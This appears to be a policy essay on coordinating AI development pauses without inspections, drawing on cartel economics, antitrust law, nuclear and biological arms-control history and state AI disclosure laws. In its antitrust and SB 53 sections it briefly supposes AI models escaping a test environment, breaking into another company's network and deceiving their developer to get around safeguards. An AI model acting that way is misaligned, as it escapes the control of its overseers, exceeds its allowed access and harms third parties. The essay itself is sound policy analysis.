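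Laboratory experiments suggest that the content of messages also matters. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages, and promises to collude also helped. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (2016) compares public price announcements with free written conversation. Conversation produced coordination on high prices in every type of market tested, and it made more difference when there were more firms. When firms differed, announcements raised prices but produced little sign of coordination. Developers differ in size, funding and progress, and most safety notices are announcements, so this result is evidence against relying on such notices to support joint restraint.

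### Does AI have the same ingredients?

No study described here applies these models to AI developers, so the comparison is an inference. It holds only if the parties have three things that the successful cartels had: private signals that change when someone cheats, many rounds of interaction, and a punishment they would be willing to carry out.

Similar test results would not show that two developers are both holding back. If they ran the same tests on models of similar size, their results would probably be similar while both held back. But a developer that secretly trained a larger model could keep testing the old one and report those results, which would match its rival's as well as before. A firm that cuts its price can't keep its reports in line with its rival's this way, because the cut changes the sales figures it needs to predict its rival's report.

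The mechanism works only if secret training disturbs something that the cheating developer cannot reconstruct. Delivery times for AI chips are one possibility. Two developers with ordinary orders might see similar delays, while one that secretly placed a huge order might no longer know what delays its rival was seeing. But many other things affect delivery times, so the link may be too weak to be useful. Restraint in releasing models is easier to monitor, but only because releases are visible anyway, so the reports add little.

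It is also doubtful that there would be enough rounds. If a round lasts six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's delay, three rounds take about four months. If the leading companies are as close together as Amodei says, a run kept secret for three rounds could change which company is ahead. A cartel selling lysine, by contrast, could expect to be selling much the same product years later.

Punishment may be the hardest requirement to meet, because a developer that punishes a rival by racing adds to the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. The breakdown of a cartel, by contrast, costs its members money but benefits their customers. At a danger of 0.2, one developer racing alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each round, and two racing together have a 36% chance. A developer that cares about safety might therefore not carry out the threat, and its rival may expect it not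 to.

The two might also agree to forgive the cheating and start again, since both would gain from doing so. In theory, this prospect weakens the threat of punishment, because a cheat that expects forgiveness has less to fear. In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, however, the chance to renegotiate made collusion easier. Their participants risked only some of their earnings, though, and could not cause a disaster by punishing one another.

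A milder punishment could be enough if rivals discovered cheating quickly. Suppose *d* is 0.8 and a developer caught cheating starts holding back again but incurs a penalty in every later round. If the rival discovers the cheating after one round, a penalty of 0.25 per round is enough to deter it. If discovery takes three rounds, the penalty must be about 0.95. Both are less than the 1.72 per round that the cheater would lose in a renewed race. Developers could impose such a penalty by shutting the cheater out of shared safety research or charging it for rivals' lost business, but the cheater would have to accept the penalty rather than race.

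Companies outside the arrangement are another problem. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, list three tasks for a cartel: agreeing on terms, enforcing them and keeping new firms out. An AI company that had not joined could catch up while the members waited, and the members could not threaten to end cooperation that already benefited it.

### When there may be no next round

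Punishment can't hurt a developer that has already gained a permanent lead. Suppose a developer that cheats has a chance *w* of gaining such a lead before its rival discovers the cheating, and then gets 4 in every round whatever the rival does. At a danger of 0.2, the condition for restraint becomes (1 − *w*)*d*ᴸ ≥ 0.37. If discovery takes three rounds, *d* must be at least 0.90 when *w* is 0.5, compared with 0.72 when *w* is 0. If *w* is above 0.63, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint.

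Cooperation is even harder to sustain when developers know which round will be the last. In a prisoner's dilemma, both race in the last round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Since they will race then whatever happens, they also have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. It does not apply to a stag hunt, because a developer that expects its rival to hold back in the last round wants to hold back too.

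If nobody knows when the rounds will end, restraint is still possible, but *d* must account for the chance that the current round is the last. Suppose developers are patient enough to give the next round a weight of 0.95 if it is certain to happen, but there is a 30% chance each time that someone takes a decisive lead first. Their effective *d* is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. At a danger of 0.2, that supports restraint if they discover cheating after one round, but not if discovery takes three. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as developers come to believe that a decisive breakthrough is close, which is when many of them would consider restraint most valuable.

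Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes how the same problem affects a reputation for honesty. A listener receives reports from a sender who may be a friend with the same interests as hers or an enemy with opposite ones. She acts on each report and afterwards learns whether it was true. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy often does too while little is at stake, to preserve the listener's trust. It lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing that trust, and she then stops believing it.

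How much a good record proves therefore depends on what a dishonest sender would have done. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be acting in good or bad faith. If a developer in bad faith would lie about half of all minor matters, three true reports on such matters raise the regulator's confidence in the developer's good faith to 89%. If a developer in bad faith would lie only about a decisive breakthrough, the same three reports leave that confidence at 50%.

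Sobel's listener also learns the truth after each report. If nobody can ever check whether a developer started a training run in January because of a promise or because its chips arrived late, its announcement about the run adds nothing to its record of honesty. A regulator that wanted unchecked reports to become more credible over time could ask for claims that events will later confirm or refute, and give most weight to those that were damaging for the developer to admit.

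### What antitrust law allows

The cartel research is awkward for advocates of joint restraint because it describes conduct that antitrust law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements outright, including most that fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

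Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to the four versions of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*:

| Version | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, provided there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails its tests | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
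| Mutual auditor | Each contracts with the same auditor and pauses when any developer's model fails | Considerable, although independent and objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| Legal requirement | They pause because a law or regulation tells them to | None for obeying it |

Courts have held that firms do not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act merely by watching one another and behaving alike, so a developer may pause alone and hope that others will follow. A conditional offer ("we will wait if you do") is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought antitrust cases against companies that publicly invited competitors to collude, even when the competitors did not accept.

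The plaintiffs in one lawsuit already cite public statements about restraint as evidence of an agreement. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that they made the deal largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. They say slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

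The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a federal judge refused in November to separate SpaceXAI from the case. That ruling does not settle whether publicly agreeing with an essay counts as a legal agreement.

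The companies could not defend themselves simply by arguing that competition in AI is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price because, it said, such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. The companies would have a better chance if they could show that a narrow, temporary pause made some useful product or joint research possible.

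The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research, gives only limited help. It requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and lets the ventures limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests that Congress amend it to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

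He also discusses OpenAI's promise in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AI with human-level abilities. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival presumably requires the rival's consent, and might turn the arrangement into an agreement to limit output. OpenAI would also have to hold back near the end of the race, when, according to the theory of repeated games, it has the least reason to do so.

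### Why a regulator's presence is not enough

In the 1930s, major American oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price. They later argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged the programme, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that even tacit approval by officials would not have given the companies immunity. By this reasoning, AI developers might still be liable if a regulator invited them to a meeting, proposed a six-week pause and watched them agree to it.

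Antitrust immunity usually depends on legislation. A state can exempt companies from antitrust law if it clearly adopts a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises their conduct, but an office that only hosted talks would not meet the supervision requirement. Federal courts recognize an unwritten exemption only where antitrust law clearly conflicts with a regulatory scheme that Congress has created. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence for certain voluntary agreements that serve national defence. The government must sponsor and supervise the agreement, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. It is unclear whether a pause in AI training would qualify.

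Agencies can reassure companies more quickly. The Justice Department has a business review procedure through which it tells companies how it is likely to respond to a proposed collaboration. In December 2024, the department and the FTC, which share antitrust enforcement, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead's 2025 paper notes that agency guidance does not prevent private lawsuits and that a new administration can change its enforcement priorities. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also lists private litigation among the risks for companies that consider a joint slowdown.

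Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 2026, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. He explained that they want barriers to protect them from new competitors, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A regulator would have the same concern about an established developer biased towards more delay.

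Other officials doubt that an exemption is necessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet with any leading developer that had a specific concern, and that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller agrees that there is more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, according to a summary of his views in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to argue both sides.

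Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the developers would discuss. A 2014 joint statement by the two agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers it a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for talks about the pace of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has said that his company needs no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. A developer can probably tell its rivals that a certain kind of model broke out of its test environment, but it takes a much greater legal risk if it agrees with them on how many months they will all wait.

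## What did unverified restraint achieve in arms control?

Antitrust law does not stop governments from agreeing to joint restraint, and they have done so several times without inspections. In 1958 the nuclear powers stopped testing on the basis of public statements. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was legally binding, but it gave its members no right to inspect one another.

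### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1958, just after finishing a long series of nuclear weapons tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they had planned, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

American officials were considering a pause in testing at a time that suited them. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* includes a draft announcement in which President Eisenhower would confirm that summer's tests in the Pacific, rule out any more for two years, and call this policy consistent with American security interests. According to the memorandum, acting alone was appealing because the government could suspend tests at its own discretion but could not change its disarmament proposals without consulting its allies.

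On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, but the Soviet Union kept testing for a few more days. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue to refrain from testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing.

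Eisenhower could be patient because he would soon know about any large test in the atmosphere. Moscow had never given advance notice of any test, according to Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning Resumption of Nuclear Tests by the U.S.S.R*, but the United States had still been able to announce a Soviet explosion in 1956. Underground explosions were harder to detect, and the two sides' experts argued about how well seismic instruments could detect them. In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty covering only the environments "that can now be effectively controlled", as Eisenhower (1960) put it in *The President's News Conference*.

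The smallest experiments were even harder. The United States had said it would continue laboratory work on weapons during the pause, and scientists at Los Alamos carried out experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. Governments still argue about such experiments. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that the State Department, in a report covering 2020, accused Russia of creating nuclear yield in breach of the American "zero-yield" standard.

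In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their pause in nuclear testing to 31 December. The Soviet Union then promised not to test until another country did. Time magazine observed that the Americans now had to either take the blame for testing first or let the suspension continue. Some Americans wanted to resume anyway. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reports that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for new tests, for instance underground, because the country must not fall behind.

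Two days before the voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing expired, Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). A draft statement that the Atomic Energy Commission (1959) prepared the next day mentions inquiries about its readiness to resume testing.

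After that the United States promised only to give warning before testing, yet none of the three countries tested for another 20 months, longer than the 14 months the American pledge to refrain had lasted. The pledge therefore cannot fully explain the pause. Negotiations were still going on, no government wanted to be the first to resume testing, and each expected the others to follow if it did. But the pledges probably helped to create that reluctance, since the first country to test would have had less to explain if nobody had promised anything.

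France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961, while the moratorium was still in force, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare to resume testing. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume, citing the French tests among other reasons. It tested on 1 September and carried out more than 50 explosions by early November, including the largest in history. The United States held a small underground test within weeks but did not begin a major atmospheric series until April 1962.

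The breach was visible at once, but the preparations for it had gone unseen and gave the Soviet Union a lead of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing. In March 1962 President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. The treaty the three countries signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from outside the others' territory, but it did not ban underground tests.

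### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons such as nuclear artillery shells. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched ones. It would also remove tactical weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

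Bush did not consult Soviet leaders beforehand or make his cuts conditional on a response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*. A treaty would have taken far longer. The two countries had spent nine years negotiating the START treaty on long-range weapons, which they signed in July 1991, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union no longer existed.

The American cuts were large and quick. The United States began dismantling about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for short-range missiles. It took about 500 weapons off ships and submarines, and a related NATO decision removed another 700 air-delivered weapons from Europe. The withdrawals were complete by mid-1992. Destroying the weapons took until 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

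Outsiders are most confident that the Soviet side removed weapons from other countries' territory. Ukraine and Belarus were the last Soviet republics other than Russia to hold any, and the last of these weapons had left by late spring 1992. The Congressional Research Service credits Gorbachev's pledge with spurring these removals, although Soviet forces had probably removed the weapons in Eastern Europe before he made it.

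How much Russia cut is much less certain. A Russian general said in 2007 that the country had cut its tactical weapons by 50% in the air force, 60% in missile defence and 30% on submarines. These percentages are hard to convert into numbers of weapons because nobody outside Russia knew the original totals. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 run from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. In 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry claimed that Russia had cut the arsenal by 75% overall, which would leave 3,000 weapons on the lowest estimate and about 5,400 on the highest.

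The true number now appears to be lower than either. In March 2026 the US military put it at "up to 2,000", and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 1,794, though without much confidence. Most of the launchers can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so counting launchers would not establish the number of nuclear warheads. Russia would have retired many old warheads anyway, which also accounts for some of the decline.

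The main dispute is over Gorbachev and Yeltsin's promise to eliminate all nuclear warheads for the army's short-range missiles. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials that he could not say whether Russia would carry out all its pledges, and by 2020 the US government had concluded that Russia no longer felt bound by this promise. It also judged that Russia was still keeping some of its other pledges and had probably made the reductions it claimed. Since the pledges came in speeches, nobody had defined exactly which weapons they covered or what it meant to eliminate them.

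Each country's compliance closely matched its interests. The Soviet army was withdrawing eastward, out of range of American artillery shells and short-range missiles, so those weapons had lost most of their purpose. Removing weapons from ships eased tensions with Japan and New Zealand over port visits. After the attempted coup of August 1991, Bush also wanted Moscow to secure its scattered warheads, and Gorbachev had good reason to want the same.

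Russia's interests later changed as its conventional forces became weaker than NATO's. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that Russia came to describe tactical nuclear weapons as an offset to Western superiority. Russia kept the army warheads it had promised to destroy. Bush's announcement affected how soon each side acted and gave Gorbachev political cover for matching it, but it could not make Russia keep its promise once its interests had changed.

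The lack of a treaty has also left a lasting grievance. Sokov's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons (TNW)* says the informal arrangement of 1991 is still the only one that covers tactical nuclear weapons. In February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno called Russia's larger number of them an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

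### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little for a country with a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

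The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and much of its work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak from the site but could not prove it. They learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

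American restraint did not reassure the Soviet side either. Nixon had told the truth, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed him and had assumed that the Americans had a secret programme too. They used this disbelief to justify their own work. Alibek changed his mind after visiting American sites in 1991.

In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the first year, 1987, while continuing its weapons programme. Fewer than half of the members took part in any given year until the early 2020s.

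Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, conclude that low participation, doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access have limited the declarations' value. The website behind UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024) makes a declaration public only if the country consents. The Soviet example shows that a completed declaration may prove little. A missing declaration also proves little, because many of the countries that do not submit one have few relevant laboratories and few officials to fill in the forms.

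Preparing a declaration can still help a government keep track of its own laboratories, as the monitoring group CBW Events notes. According to the group, countries have long disagreed over other voluntary transparency measures, which some see as a way to test ideas for future verification and others see as a distraction from formal verification. A working group has a mandate to consider both transparency and verification, including legally binding measures, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Progress has been slow. CBW Events records that members held no substantive discussions at their annual meetings in 2023 and 2024.

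### How the cases compare with AI

| | Test moratorium | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding? | No | No | Yes |
| What could a rival see? | Tests in the atmosphere, but not small underground tests or preparations | Withdrawals from other countries, but little of what happened inside Russia | Very little |
| How long did restraint last? | About 34 months | The United States completed its cuts; Russia made many but kept some army warheads | The Soviet Union never held back |
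| What ended it? | Soviet tests in September 1961 | No formal end; Russia stopped observing one pledge | The convention survived the breach |
| What did one breach gain? | A lead of some months | Little, given the other weapons each side had | A secret arsenal with no counterpart |
| Was the activity still wanted? | Yes, on both sides | Not much in the United States; increasingly in Russia | Not in the United States; yes in the Soviet Union |

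The worst breach in the three cases was of the legally binding promise. Three cases are too few to show that legal force makes no difference, but legal force could hardly deter the Soviet Union when other members could neither prove a violation nor punish it.

Releasing an AI model resembles an atmospheric test, because everyone can see it. Training a model in secret is closer to the Soviet biological programme. A data centre that serves customers can also train a new model, just as an institute that studied vaccines could also develop weapons. But training the largest models takes far more equipment than growing bacteria and may be harder to hide.

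A pause in AI training would also share a weakness of the test moratorium, since the other side could prepare during it. A developer could collect data, write software and run small experiments while it waited, then start at full speed. Anthropic's smaller-scale work during its delay resembles the laboratory work that the United States openly continued after 1958.

Large breaches are easier to detect than small ones. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia stopped sharing data after September 2022. The State Department later expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of that year. A small excess may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, because a few extra warheads change little.

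Even a large breach of New START's limits would have been slow. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%. It could arm its bombers within hours or days, but loading all its submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on its land-based missiles could take years. The United States would have time to respond. The Soviet lead of nearly eight months in 1961 did not upset the nuclear balance because both sides already had enough weapons to destroy each other. The same lead would matter much more among AI companies that are rarely more than a few months apart.

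AI compares least favorably with arms control in what the parties would have to give up. The United States gave up artillery shells it no longer needed, whereas AI developers would give up the models they most want to build. Developers might more easily promise to abandon something of little commercial value, or to improve their protection against theft, which each of them wants anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar shared interest in 1991, when both worried that Soviet warheads could be lost or stolen.

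Cold War governments also had satellites, seismic stations and spies, which companies generally lack. Even expert outsiders depend on what governments choose to reveal. When the US military published its total for Russian warheads in March 2026, its first such disclosure in more than three decades, Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate of Russia's tactical weapons by about 300, from 1,477. A regulator with access to intelligence could therefore help developers judge one another's claims, though it might have to protect its sources.

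### The cases nobody recorded

All three cases are famous, which makes them a skewed sample, like the cartels that the authorities caught. Historians have more reason to study promises that led to a treaty, a large withdrawal or a scandal than announcements that no rival answered. The Soviet halt of March 1958 is remembered mainly because a successful moratorium followed it. If many other offers of restraint went unanswered and were forgotten, success is rarer than the famous cases suggest.

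Undetected cheating also makes unverified promises look more effective than they are. An observer in 1978 might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the anthrax leak had not yet happened and no senior scientist had defected. Some promises that now seem to have worked may also have been broken in secret.

The bias can also make unverified restraint look less successful than it was. A government that decides against a weapons programme because it believes a rival's assurance may leave little trace of the decision, while people remember a spectacular betrayal for decades. But the hidden failures are more worrying for AI, because failures are most likely to go unnoticed when promises are hardest to check.

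## What makes a false notice costly without inspections?

The Soviet Union faced few consequences for its misleading declarations about biological research until one of its scientists defected. A developer might be more reluctant to mislead a regulator if a false notice put it at a disadvantage even when nobody inspects its data centres. The deterrent could be a legal penalty, the regulator's suspicion when evidence is missing, the expense of the notice itself, or a sanction the developer accepted in advance.

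### How an imperfect penalty helps

Lying has no direct cost in the Crawford-Sobel model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds one that grows with the size of the lie. This cost might come from the risk that an audit exposes the lie, the work of falsifying results, or a dislike of lying. In the paper's main example, it is *k* times the square of the gap between the truth and the claim. If *k* is 1, misstating the danger by 0.3 hurts a developer as much as a delay that differs by 0.3 from the length the developer prefers.

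Suppose a developer's bias is 0.3, which is too large for a regulator to learn anything from free talk. Kartik's formulas, adapted to a developer that wants less delay, give these results when *k* is 1:

| True danger | Reported danger | Regulator's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Below about 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |

Almost every developer understates the danger, but the regulator knows by how much and corrects for it. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.7 has to understate it too, because the regulator would take a report of 0.7 to mean about 0.89. The correction fails only for the safest models. Their developers would each like to claim less danger than the others, but none can claim less than zero, so they all make the same claim and get the same delay. As in the Crawford-Sobel model, reports of high danger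 are therefore more precise than reports of low danger.

A weaker penalty also helps, up to a point:

| Lying cost *k* | What the regulator learns | Its average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | Nothing | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | The exact danger, if it is above 0.8 | 0.043 |
| 1 | The exact danger, if it is above 0.4 | 0.005 |

Without lying costs, the regulator's best option with this developer is to set a minimum delay, which leaves a loss of 0.054. Even at *k* = 0.25, the regulator does better by asking the developer.

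A developer might avoid lying by staying silent or being vague. Kartik shows that the results can still hold if the sender always wants to look as good as possible and the receiver assumes the worst. The regulator would then treat silence as a report of maximum danger and "between 0.2 and 0.6" as a report of 0.6.

All this requires the regulator to know the developer's bias and how strongly it is deterred from lying, since otherwise the regulator can't tell how much to correct a report. Unless the developer dislikes lying or finds it laborious, something has to expose lies at least occasionally. Without inspectors, that has to be employees, leaks, accidents or lawsuits.

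### Legal duties in California and New York

California and New York have made it illegal for developers to mislead people about the gravest risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended text of New York's. Much of the wording is identical. Both laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but their main penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

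| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if the incident threatens lives | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
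| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general only | The attorney general only |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who deal with critical safety risks | None in the act |

Both laws forbid a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or the developer's management of it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The ban would clearly cover a false notice that a model had passed its biological weapons tests, but it might not cover a false notice that training will start in January, unless a court counted the timing as part of managing catastrophic risk. The ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would probably not apply to a developer that sincerely announced a pause and later changed its mind.

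The fines are small. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If it thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, it would expect to lose at most $100,000 in fines from a false statement, and it might gain months of extra sales. In Kartik's terms, *k* from the fine alone is probably close to zero. The publicity of a lawsuit could cost a developer far more than the fine, but only if customers and investors cared.

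The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone. The incident would count if the model had deceived its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happened during a test designed to provoke such behavior.

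Incident reports go to a state office, and both states exempt them from public records laws. This confidentiality may encourage candor, as it does with a mediator, but it also keeps rivals from seeing the reports. California's office can forward reports to other parts of government, while the public gets an anonymous summary once a year. A developer deciding whether to race would learn nothing from its rival's report unless an official found a lawful way to pass on the warning.

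Both laws could make a developer's voluntary promises legally binding, which lawmakers may not have intended. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can face the same penalties for failing to follow it. If its framework said it would stop training after a failed test, it would be legally required to do so. The developer could still drop the promise by amending the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

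### Employees who know the truth

California's whistleblower rules make false statements more likely to be exposed. A developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and it may not use contracts to prevent such disclosures. If the employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

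The rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees that a training run has started in secret may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to the Assembly's analysis. The rules do not protect disclosures to journalists or rivals.

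A ban on false statements may also discourage true ones. A reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that companies can reduce their legal risk by not talking about catastrophic risk. This objection has less force where the law requires disclosure, as when a large developer releases a new model and must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. But no provision requires a developer to announce a pause, so a cautious lawyer might well advise against a voluntary notice.

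### False statements to investors

A company that sells shares to the public faces a stronger threat. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim much of what they lost when the shares fell. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion, according to Tech Trenches, so its potential liability for a false prospectus is thousands of times larger than a fine under SB 53.

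Investor lawsuits punish some lies better than others. If a company hides a dangerous test result and its shares collapse when the truth emerges, investors have an obvious claim. If it pretends to have delayed a training run that went ahead, they may have lost nothing, since the company made more progress than they thought. They would have reason to sue only if the pretence had raised the share price or concealed a risk that later hurt it. The lie would mainly harm a rival that had slowed down in response, but the rival could not sue as an investor because it would not have bought shares in reliance on the prospectus.

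Careful drafting also weakens the threat. Anthropic's statement that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining for "more than a month" would be consistent with many different timelines.

### Why silence can give a developer away

Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) and Sanford Grossman (also 1981) explained why people may reveal verifiable information, such as an authentic test log, even when they don't have to. A buyer who knows that a salesman could prove his product's quality will take the salesman's silence as a bad sign.

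Suppose a test gives every model one of three grades, each equally likely. The regulator would set a delay of 1 month for low danger, 6 months for moderate danger and 8 months for high danger, and every developer wants the shortest delay. If all developers stayed silent, the regulator would set the average, 5 months. A developer with a low-danger grade would therefore show its log and wait 1 month. Silence would then mean moderate or high danger, and the regulator would set 7 months, so a developer with a moderate grade would show its log too. Only developers with a high-danger grade would stay silent, so the regulator would know their grade without seeing the log and set 8 months.

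The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how this reasoning fails when the receiver can't tell whether the sender has any evidence. Suppose that half of developers have no grade, because they never ran the test or it was inconclusive, and that they can't prove this. Their models have an average danger that calls for 5 months. Developers with a low-danger grade still show their logs. Those with the other two grades now stay silent and hide among the untested:

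| Developer | Delay if the regulator knows everyone has a grade | Delay if half have none |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 1 month | 1 month |
| Moderate danger | 6 months | 5.8 months |
| High danger | 8 months | 5.8 months |
| No grade | – | 5.8 months |

The developer with the most dangerous model gains more than two months by passing off a bad result as an inconclusive one. Even if 90% of developers had a grade, it would get 7.25 months instead of 8. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who does the same thing. The paper finds that some information always stays hidden in such cases.

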